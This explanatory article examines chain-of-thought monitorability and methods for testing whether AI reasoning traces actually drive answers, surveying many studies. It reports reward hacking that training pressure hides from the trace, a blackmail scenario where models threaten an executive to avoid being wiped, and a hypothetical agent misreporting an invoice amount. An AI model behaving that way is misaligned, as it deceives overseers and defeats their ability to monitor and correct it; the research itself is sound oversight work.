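Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning it tries not to supervise. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, has made models much more capable without written reasoning.

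OpenAI's researchers followed this up in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which studied two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models can do more without a trace as their *perplexity* falls, meaning that they predict text better, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its trace, as can training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

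draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and greater ability without a trace. Correlation across models can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves with it. But if the link is causal, the problem will be hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining.

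Architecture's role in Astra's decline is disputed. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses a looped design, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitoring is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

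Doubling a model's depth could account for almost the whole jump from 6 minutes to 40. The post on Astra's architecture cites a rough estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without a trace. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes log₂(40/6) ≈ 2.74 doublings, which by this rule requires 1.3 to the power of 2.74, or about 2.05, times as many layers.

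That calculation is only rough, because the estimate comes from experiments on open models with several confounding factors, and looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Pachocki's comparison was also with GPT-4, not with the models that reached 6 minutes. The calculation does show that a model can stay within a factor of two of GPT-4 and still get much of its ability to work without written reasoning from greater depth, but it doesn't show that looping caused the jump.

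Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in the same post, also notes that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a model whose number of loops is low now but easy to increase. It is unclear whether more loops would help. One small research model ran with 64 loops, while the largest looped model the post mentions uses two.

Pressure on the trace during training is a better understood cause, at least on a small scale. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits how its developers score a task instead of doing it properly. In a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text, the share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly direct evidence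 that training on a trace can remove true statements from it. It doesn't show that this happened to Astra, since Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried to avoid supervising the reasoning. But the blurred line that Pachocki describes could let some of the same pressure through.

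## Change the trace and compare the agent's response with the prediction

A model's architecture and training can give people reasons to trust its trace or doubt it, but they don't settle whether a given agent uses the trace in the way it reads. To find that out, a tester has to edit the trace and see what the agent does. The procedure is:

1. Pick a step that corresponds to a variable in the high-level model, such as the amount in the invoice note.
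2. Choose a new value, and work out from the high-level model what the agent should do with it.
3. Change the step, and delete everything the agent wrote after it.
4. Let the agent continue from there.
5. Repeat this with other edits, inputs and runs, and count how often the agent does what the high-level model predicts.

Each run checks one case of the commuting condition. The tester deletes the later text because it still contains the consequences of the old value. If the tester changes "Amount: 420" to "Amount: 620" but keeps a later remark that the amount is under the limit, the agent reads two conflicting statements, and the clerk's model gives no clear prediction.

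### Why a changed answer is not enough

Suppose a trace contains a subtotal of 120, then adds 67 to get 187, and a tester changes the subtotal to 206. If the agent then answers 273, it has added 67 to the new subtotal, as the trace would lead us to predict. If it answers 190 or gives up, the edit has affected it, but that is no evidence that it treats the number as a subtotal, because any damage to the text might have had the same effect.

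In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) count an edit as a success only if the model then gives the predicted answer. The model has to follow a chain of two to six invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and write down each step. Each edit replaces the result of one step with another invented name, and the facts in the prompt lead from that name to one final answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave that answer after 88.2% of 873 edits, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so after 67.6% of its edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat such rates as upper bounds, because replacing the model's activations at the same step produced the predicted answer less often.

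When an agent can only pay or hold, changing its decision always means switching to the other option, so the stricter rule adds nothing. An agent that holds every note that looks a bit odd would match every prediction of "hold". The tester therefore also needs edits that should turn a hold into a payment, such as changing 620 to 420, and edits that should make no difference, such as changing 420 to 430.

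### Tan's arithmetic problems

*Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) seems to be the first paper to test written reasoning as a causal abstraction in this way. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Google's PaLM Bison on school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised PaLM Bison's accuracy from 17.3% to 65.9%, and the other two models also improved a lot. But asking for reasoning might improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the steps.

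Tan picked 100 problems at random, graded the reasoning by hand, and kept the 27 problems that all three models had solved with correct reasoning and correct arithmetic. In one of them, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit. PaLM Bison wrote that there are 6 * 20 = 120 raspberries in the clusters and 120 + 67 = 187 in total. As a causal model, this is:

clusters = 6 × 20

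total = clusters + 67

The intervention clusters ← 206 replaces the first equation and leaves the second unchanged, so the predicted total is 206 + 67 = 273. Tan changed 120 to 206 in the text, cut everything after that sentence, and let PaLM Bison continue at temperature zero. It wrote 206 + 67 = 273, which counts as a success. A model that didn't use its written subtotal would have answered 187 again.

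Tan tried up to ten values for each variable, leaving out any that led to absurd results such as a negative number of objects. This produced between 1,323 and 1,403 edits per model. The table shows the average share of edits after which the model gave the predicted answer.

| Model | Edits to numbers in the question | Edits to intermediate steps in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% |
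| Command | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% |

Only the right-hand column tests the trace, because Tan's other changes were to numbers given in the question. If the models had ignored their own steps, the rates in that column would have been close to zero. So the steps clearly affected the answers, mostly in the way their text suggests.

But GPT-3.5, the most accurate of the three models on GSM8K, followed its intermediate steps least. Its results also varied widely between problems. It gave the predicted answer after every edit to an intermediate step on two of the 27 problems, and after none of the edits on two others. On one of the problems where GPT-3.5 never gave the predicted answer, both of the other models always did.

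These are old results on easy problems, from models not yet trained to reason at length. The 27 problems are also a favourable selection, since every trace was correct. The design is still good because each edit implies a specific number that the model is unlikely to reach by chance.

### When the model rejects the edit

In another of Tan's problems, seven bottles of soda cost $21, four bottles of water cost $8, and David wants to buy three bottles of soda and two of water. Tan changed the price of one bottle of water in GPT-3.5's trace from $2 to $49. The causal model predicts an answer of 3 × 3 + 2 × 49 = $107, but GPT-3.5 continued, "Oops, it looks like there was a mistake in the previous calculation", recalculated the price as $2 and answered $13.

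The score counts this as a failure, just as if the model had continued with $2 and never mentioned the $49. The two cases are very different, because a model has to read the $49 to correct it. As Tan points out, self-correction requires the model both to use the edited text and to have another way of getting the right value.

| What the model does after the edit | Answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
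| Calculates with $49 | $107 | It uses the step as written |
| Objects to $49 and recalculates | $13 | It reads the step but can replace it |
| Carries on with $2 without comment | $13 | It doesn't need the written step |
| Does something else | Any other number | The edit disturbed it |

This conflict is built into tests where the numbers in the question fix every intermediate result, because any edit to one of those results is a mistake that a careful model should catch. The original invoice agent avoids this problem because call 2 reads only the note, which contains nothing that contradicts an amount of 620. If call 2 can also see the invoice, it can notice the mismatch. Self-correction is therefore a sign that the original input is still available at the later step, and the high-level model needs an arrow from the input to that step.

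A tester could put the correction into the high-level model by adding a rule such as "if a step conflicts with the question, recalculate it". The model would then predict $13 for the edited soda problem. This is legitimate if the tester writes the rule down before the runs, because a tester who adds rules afterwards could excuse nearly any failure.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) score explicit and silent corrections differently. They had OpenAI's o3 model write flawed arguments for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and code. They then placed each argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if that model had produced it. Their consistency condition allows the model to depart from the position in the text so far only if it identifies what was wrong with that position, so a silent reversal fails. They also require the inserted argument to change the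 model's position, either in its later reasoning or in its answer. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed the combined test, mostly through inconsistency. Taken literally, the combined test would also fail a model that spotted the flaw, said so and returned to its original answer, which is sensible behaviour.

Han and colleagues also describe an obstacle to testing commercial models. Providers often check that the reasoning sent back to a model is what the model wrote, so outsiders can't edit it. Pasting false reasoning into the conversation instead doesn't work well, because models tend to treat it as something the user said. Testing is easier for a company whose agent is made of several calls, since the company controls the notes passed between calls.

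### Following errors but not corrections

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applied Tan's idea to 12 models and four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written intermediate result into the answer. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and then adds up the points. Flipping an item changes the correct total by a known amount.

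They first counted how often a model's answer followed from its own unedited list, and then how often the answer followed from the list both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower. The worst case was the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on a task where it traced a short program line by line and then gave the output. Its rate fell from 74% to 16%, probably because a model that is good at code can work out the output from the program without much need for the written trace. Testing only unedited traces would have made it look like the most faithful model on that task, although it was among the least faithful.

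Somov and colleagues found that, in most cases, models were more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct intermediate result than one that repaired a wrong result. If models ignored edits mainly because they caught mistakes, we would expect the opposite. The two groups of problems differ, however, since only problems that the model had got wrong could receive a correction, and those are probably harder.

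The gap nearly disappeared when the model had to pass its intermediate result to a tool that applied the rule. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, and that on the programming task the models had bypassed the trace. The tool experiment doesn't clearly distinguish between these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering from the original input. Using a tool is a useful fix under either explanation. In the invoice agent, the tool could be a line of ordinary code that compares the amount in the note with 500.

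### The four tests of Lanham and colleagues

Much of the later work builds on Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- *Early answering*: cut the reasoning off after some number of sentences and ask for the answer.
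- *Adding mistakes*: have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the original model continue.
- *Filler tokens*: replace all of the reasoning with dots.
- *Paraphrasing*: reword the beginning of the reasoning, then let the model continue.

Early answering results varied widely by task. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote anything. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were added. Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly affected it, so this model was apparently not using the extra tokens for hidden computation or relying on a code in the exact wording of its reasoning.

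On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than one with 175 billion to change its answer after reasoning. The larger model presumably needed the reasoning less. Results from an old model may therefore not hold for a new one.

None of these tests compares the answer with a prediction. In one example, the inserted mistake led the model to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, so it picked 4.67%, one of the two closest. This counts as a changed answer. The model seems to have followed the faulty reasoning here, but the score would have been the same if it had picked an option at random. Lanham and colleagues present the tests as ways to rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness. They did not know independently how the model reasoned, so they could not tell how much weight each test deserves.

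### Resampling a sentence

Early answering can miss the most important sentence in a trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first expects 20, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads it to 19. If a tester stops the model just after that sentence and demands an answer, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so the sentence seems to have had no effect.

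Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. They cut the trace just before a sentence S, have the model write a new sentence and everything that follows, and do this 100 times. They keep the runs in which the new sentence means something different from S, according to a numerical measure of similarity between sentences. They also run the model 100 times with S in place. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

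importance(S) = D( p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

The thirteenth sentence stands out on this measure. Across 20 traces, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still score low, because once the model has chosen a plan, it will do the calculation anyway.

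The same thing can happen to any idea that the model is likely to come back to. If a tester removes a sentence and the model writes something equivalent two lines later, the answer won't change, and the sentence will look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep removing the idea until it stays away. After each resampling, they look for the sentence in the new text that most resembles the original. If the resemblance is close enough, they resample again from there. The number of rounds that an idea survives is its *resilience*. The revised measure uses only runs from which the idea has gone completely:

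importance++(S) = D( p(answer | nothing like S from this point on) ‖ p(answer | S) )

### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a scenario that other researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. A model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for an invented company. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. Their traces often contain remarks such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

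Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Before they accounted for removed ideas coming back, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. With the revised measure, sentences that formed a plan mattered most, and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the runs ended in blackmail, that would correspond to a change of only two to four percentage points. Sentences about self-preservation were also the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds, and inserting them made little difference.

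So the remarks about survival had little effect on the outcome. The models may still have had a motive of that kind. The emails about the wipe remain after "My primary goal is survival" is deleted, and the model could draw the same conclusion from them in its activations without writing it down. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding that is suggestive but doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part. The result is still awkward for a reader of the trace, because the sentence that looks most like a motive could be removed without changing the outcome.

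### Edits the model could have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Tan's edit is off-policy, because PaLM Bison would hardly ever have written 206 after 6 * 20. To make an on-policy edit, Macar and colleagues sample many next sentences from the model and choose one with the meaning they want, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

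They compared on-policy sentences with three kinds of off-policy edit, all intended to discourage blackmail: sentences written by hand, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in another context. The off-policy sentences mostly had effects close to zero, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail altogether. A tester who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the trace hardly influenced the decision.

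The model's immediate reactions to the edits explain part of this. It ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the on-policy ones, though the share of edits that made it change its plan was similar, at 64.7% and 67.4%. The sentences also differ in how closely they relate to the surrounding text. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One of the on-policy sentences was "However, that's speculative", which directly followed a speculative idea about who might have a passcode. The more relevant objection would likely have more effect, whoever wrote it.

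On mathematics problems, by contrast, the model ignored 32.3% of the on-policy sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, so handwritten edits are not always weak. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

On-policy edits are best for finding out what matters in the agent's normal work, but handwritten edits are necessary for testing combinations that haven't come up yet. For example, call 1 never adds decimals to the note for an ordinary invoice, so resampling on such invoices would never expose the layout agent.

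### Cheaper methods and what they assume

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length needs 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is about half as long as the original trace, the total is around 30 million tokens.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) uses far fewer runs. One model rewrites the first step of an agent's trace to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there. A second model rates how similar the new answer is to the old one, from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 minus that rating. A case counts as a violation if the answer stays nearly the same despite the contradiction. For an agent based on GPT-4o, the violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes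 that many traces are "Reasoning Theater".

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In one case, the edit denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave nearly its original answer. Khanzadeh notes that agents often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to what they knew. An agent that does this has read its trace and rejected a false statement in it, but it gets the same score as an agent that never read the trace. Any change of answer also improves the score, whether or not the edited step would lead to it. And the paper describes 500 questions in one place and 30 audits in another, so it is hard to say how precise the rates are.

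*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that generates no new text. It deletes one sentence at a time from a finished trace and measures how much this lowers the model's probability for each later sentence, whose wording stays the same. It then fits a linear model in which every earlier sentence adds to or subtracts from the log probability of each later one. The method takes roughly one pass over the text per sentence and produces a table of which sentences supported which others.

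AttriCoT's estimates were better than those of a low-compute method from Bogdan and colleagues, which blocks the model's attention to one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of that method, depending on the model. But the score measures how much a sentence's log probability falls when the sentences ranked most important to it are deleted, which is nearly what AttriCoT is built to estimate.

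Deleting one sentence at a time also misleads when a trace states the same fact twice. Removing either copy changes little, so both seem unimportant. A version of AttriCoT that also deletes pairs of sentences did only slightly better, and its linear model still cannot represent redundancy between two sentences.

| Method | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | Cost for a trace of 144 sentences | Main assumption |
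|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, from Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence, which the model rewrites | Shift in the final answers | 14,400 continuations | A similarity score can tell when the meaning has changed |
| Repeated resampling, from Macar and colleagues | An idea, each time it comes back | Shift in the final answers | More than 14,400 continuations | The same, for the whole of the later text |
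| Project Ariadne, from Khanzadeh | The first step, which a model contradicts | Similarity of the new answer to the old one | One continuation, plus calls to write the edit and judge the answer | A faithful agent would go along with the contradiction |
| AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues | Each sentence, by deletion | Probability of the later text as it stands | About 150 passes, with no new text | The effects of sentences add up |

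None of the four compares the agent's behaviour with what the trace predicts when read as a causal model. They are good for finding the steps that matter, but a tester still has to make a prediction and test it, as Tan did, to check that those steps play the role they appear to play. A sensible plan is to screen a long trace with AttriCoT, resample the sentences that stand out, and then test specific predictions about them.

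### Which edits to make

The edits should cover every variable in the high-level model and go in both directions. For the invoice agent, this means raising and lowering the amount across the limit, and changing the supplier's status both ways. They should also include changes that the model predicts will make no difference, such as adding decimals, changing the word order or moving from 420 to 430. Edits of this kind exposed the layout agent. Wherever possible, the new text should be something the agent might have written and should not contradict the rest of the agent's input. If a contradiction is unavoidable, the tester has to read the continuations and sort them into the four outcomes of the soda problem.

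### How many runs

A rate p measured over n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When a tester compares two conditions with 100 runs each and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points. This is enough to see that an edit changes most decisions. It is far too coarse to detect an effect of three points from one sentence, and reducing the standard error to one point would take 5,000 runs in each condition. The finding about self-preservation therefore depends on averaging over many sentences and can't show that any particular one was harmless.

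Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If an agent completes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. 100 runs on one invoice also reveal little about other invoices, so it is usually better to spread the runs over many inputs. At temperature zero, repeated runs on the same input are nearly identical, so they add almost no information. Results at temperature zero also may not hold if the agent normally runs at a higher temperature.

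### Which baseline

Suppose the agent holds an invoice in 90% of runs after the tester raises the amount in its note to 620. The edit had a large effect if the agent holds the invoice in only 5% of runs that continue from the unedited note, but little effect if that figure is 85%. To measure this baseline, the tester should cut the trace at the same place, leave the step unchanged, and let the agent continue the same number of times. Comparing the edited runs with the single original answer isn't enough, because sampling alone can change an answer.

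Another baseline measures how often an edit in the wrong place produces the predicted answer. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced activations at a step, they also made the same replacement at a random position outside it. The predicted answer appeared after 11.3% of the replacements at random positions, compared with 76.9% of those at the step. An equivalent test on text would put the new number into a sentence where it shouldn't matter, such as one that gives an invoice's reference number.

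### Which score

A divergence such as importance(S) measures how much the answers changed, but not in which direction. Like effective information, it can be just as high for an agent that always does the opposite of what the clerk expects.

Other scores depend on whether the answer is correct. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start from a trace that leads to the right answer, replace one step, let a model continue k times, and have another model grade each result v from 0 to 1. The step's score is

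1 − (v₁ + … + v_k)/k

which is high if the solution usually fails without the step. By cutting the steps with low scores, they shortened one model's solutions to GSM8K problems from about 114 tokens to 27 without losing accuracy. This is a good way to find padding, but a step can be unnecessary and still be an honest part of the reasoning, like a check that finds no mistake.

The most useful score for judging the clerk's story is the share of runs in which the agent did what the high-level model predicted. The tester should report it next to the rate for unedited runs and separately for each kind of edit, because an average can hide the worst case. Explicit corrections should also be reported separately, because an agent that follows 70% of edits and openly rejects the other 30% is a much better candidate for a readable trace than one that follows 70% and silently ignores the rest.

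## Find out whether the steps or something else settles the answer

When an agent silently ignores an edit to its trace, something other than the edited step must have produced its answer. The model's activations may have determined the answer before the model wrote reasoning that leads to it. One hidden state would then produce both the reasoning and the answer, as a drop in air pressure produces both a low barometer reading and a storm. The reasoning would predict the answer well, but editing it wouldn't change the answer, just as moving the barometer's needle wouldn't prevent the storm.

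### Two causal graphs

Suppose the company merges its two calls into one, which reads the invoice, reasons in writing and then decides. The clerk's graph for this agent is a chain:

invoice → reasoning → decision

In the common-cause graph, H is a commitment to pay or hold that forms in the activations before the model writes anything:

invoice → H, H → reasoning, H → decision

This graph has no arrow from the reasoning to the decision. The reasoning and the decision agree under both graphs, so the clerk's records can't tell them apart. Tests can:

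| Test | If the reasoning settles the decision | If H settles both |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reasoning and leave H alone | The decision follows the new reasoning | The decision stays the same |
| Change H and leave the reasoning alone | The decision stays the same | The decision changes |
| Ask for the decision before any reasoning | It often differs from the final decision | It matches the final decision |

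The last test is the weakest because a model may use its reasoning even when it doesn't need it. Both arrows can also exist in the same agent.

In a third arrangement, H shapes the reasoning and the reasoning then settles the decision. Even the original two-call agent could work this way. If call 1 were biased towards a certain supplier, it could write "420" for that supplier's invoice of 620. Call 2 would pay because of the note, as the clerk believes, and every edit to the note would have the predicted effect. Those edits would not reveal that call 1 had misreported the invoice, so the tester has to change the invoice as well.

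### Stopping the trace early

Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test cuts the reasoning off and asks for an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, do this after every sentence:

1. Let the model write its whole trace.
2. Cut the trace after sentence i, and add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer.
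3. Record the answer, A(i).
4. Repeat for every i, starting from A(0), the answer with no reasoning at all.

If every A(i) is the same, the model would have given its final answer from the start. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. For Qwen3-4B, the shares were:

| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% |
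| Writing a search query | 53.5% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% |

Across five models, one of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort, the share was 87% to 99% for choosing a tool and 8% to 31% for numeric answers. The paper's title therefore fits tool choice much better than numeric answers. Some of the changes are also noise. On the numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's answer flipped and soon flipped back an average of 3.4 times per trace.

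Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also tracked how confident the model is in each answer. They studied three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace in that model, but after only 13% to 23% in Google's gemma-4-26B.

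Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard competition problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. So the early steps matter, which counts against the model having committed to an answer before the trace began. They call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect, but altering half of the numbers in those steps still changed the answer in 28% of runs. Many of the later steps are also checks, which would matter if there were a mistake to find.

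The jump may also mark the sentence in which the model first writes its result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how much a stated answer can distort this kind of test. When a solution to a school mathematics problem ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting the last third of the solution lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. With that line removed and the reasoning left in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Given correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in only about 1%.

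A small model that reads a finished trace may copy the last line, regardless of how it reached the answer when writing the trace. Garcia found that, while writing, the model settled on its answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A tester should remove any stated answer from the trace before corrupting the steps.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask where along the trace the steps stop mattering. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one:

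loss = 100 × (gap with clean trace − gap with corrupted trace) / |gap with clean trace|

A loss of 0 means the corruption made no difference, and a negative loss means it made the model more confident in the right answer. On school mathematics, the average loss was 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma. All three models solved at least 99% of the logic puzzles about invented creatures, but the average loss there was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma, which was apparently better off without its own reasoning.

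Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, after which steps contribute little, but the evidence for a general decay is weak. The step with the largest loss came anywhere from 63% of the way through to the very end, and on the logic puzzles it was the last step for two of the three models. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting the later steps makes the measure ambiguous, since a low loss can mean either that the step was unimportant or that the earlier steps were already enough.

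### Reading a commitment from activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. To look for an early commitment to an answer, a tester runs the model on many questions and records the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, along with the final answer. The tester trains the probe on some of the questions to predict the answer from the activations, then tests it on the rest.

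Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this for five chat models with up to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks. Their probe is one direction in the space of activations:

w = (average activations before a "yes") − (average activations before a "no")

The more closely a new question's activations align with the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were above 0.99 for every model on judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

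A probe can find information that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that followed. In other cases, it stated true facts and drew a conclusion they didn't support.

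Only the second kind of case is good evidence for an arrow from H straight to the answer. In the Messi case, the false sentence may have caused the answer, since the steering acted on every token of the reasoning as well as on the answer. The models' answers were also easy to change by altering the reasoning. On spotting anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version flipped more than half of the answers in every model, even though the probe scores were almost perfect, so an answer that can be predicted in advance can still change. Cox and colleagues also tried a reasoning model, and steering flipped few of its answers.

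The probe results most relevant to agents concern tool use. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering changed this decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. This agrees with Datta and colleagues' finding that models almost never change their choice of tool while reasoning.

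A probe can also succeed because the model is about to write the name that the probe is looking for, since the activations just before a name must contain something that leads to it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They fitted two probes to the same activations, one for the candidate that the model was about to mention and one for its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, against 18.6% for guessing. In the model's conclusion, the final answer was readable 39.3% of the time four tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7% of the time one token before. A tester who had only the second probe could easily have mistaken a sign of the next word for a sign that the model had already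 decided.

This doesn't happen everywhere. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, probes could read its final answer much more easily than the next candidate it would mention. Han and colleagues can't say why, because they changed the model, the task and the type of probe together. The probes of Cox and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they read the activations before the reasoning starts.

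### Patching activations from one run into another

An *interchange intervention*, the kind of replacement that Sutter and colleagues used, copies the part of a source run that is supposed to hold a variable V into the same place in a base run. The high-level model predicts the result:

predicted answer = M_H(base, V ← the value of V in the source run)

If the base is an invoice for 420, the source is an invoice for 620 and V is the amount, the clerk's model predicts a hold. *Activation patching* is the broader term for copying activations between runs, whether or not the tester expects a particular answer.

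Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the same chains of invented facts that they used for their text edits:

1. Run the original prompt, and keep the run if every step has the right format and the answer is correct.
2. Change one fact in the prompt so that step k produces a different name, run the model again, and save the activations at that name.
3. Rerun the original up to the end of step k, replacing the activations at the name in one layer with the saved ones.
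4. Let the model continue, and check whether it reaches the answer that the new name leads to.

At layer 8 of 36, Qwen3-4B did so in 76.9% of cases. Patching the fact in the prompt itself worked in 83% of cases, so patching the written steps came close to the practical maximum. Patching a step had no effect from layer 20 on, presumably because later tokens had already received the name from lower layers.

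The text edits succeeded in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The gap in success rates was widest on the easiest chains, at 20.2 percentage points for two steps compared with 6.6 for six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore treat the text-editing rate as an upper bound on how much the model relies on its steps.

The patch could equally understate that reliance. It replaces the name in one layer, but later tokens can still read the original name from the layers below. Patching and editing the text therefore set the same high-level variable to the same value but get different results. The text edits are the better guide for a clerk who wants to know what happens when a note changes. Patching is still useful because it leaves the text unchanged, so there is no altered word for the model to reject.

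Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, remove activations instead of swapping them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. For five models and four sets of questions, they compared the features active at the answer with and without written reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but it was a poor guide to how much the shared features affected the answer. Removing those features caused an above-average drop in the answer's probability in 54% of the cases with above-average overlap, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

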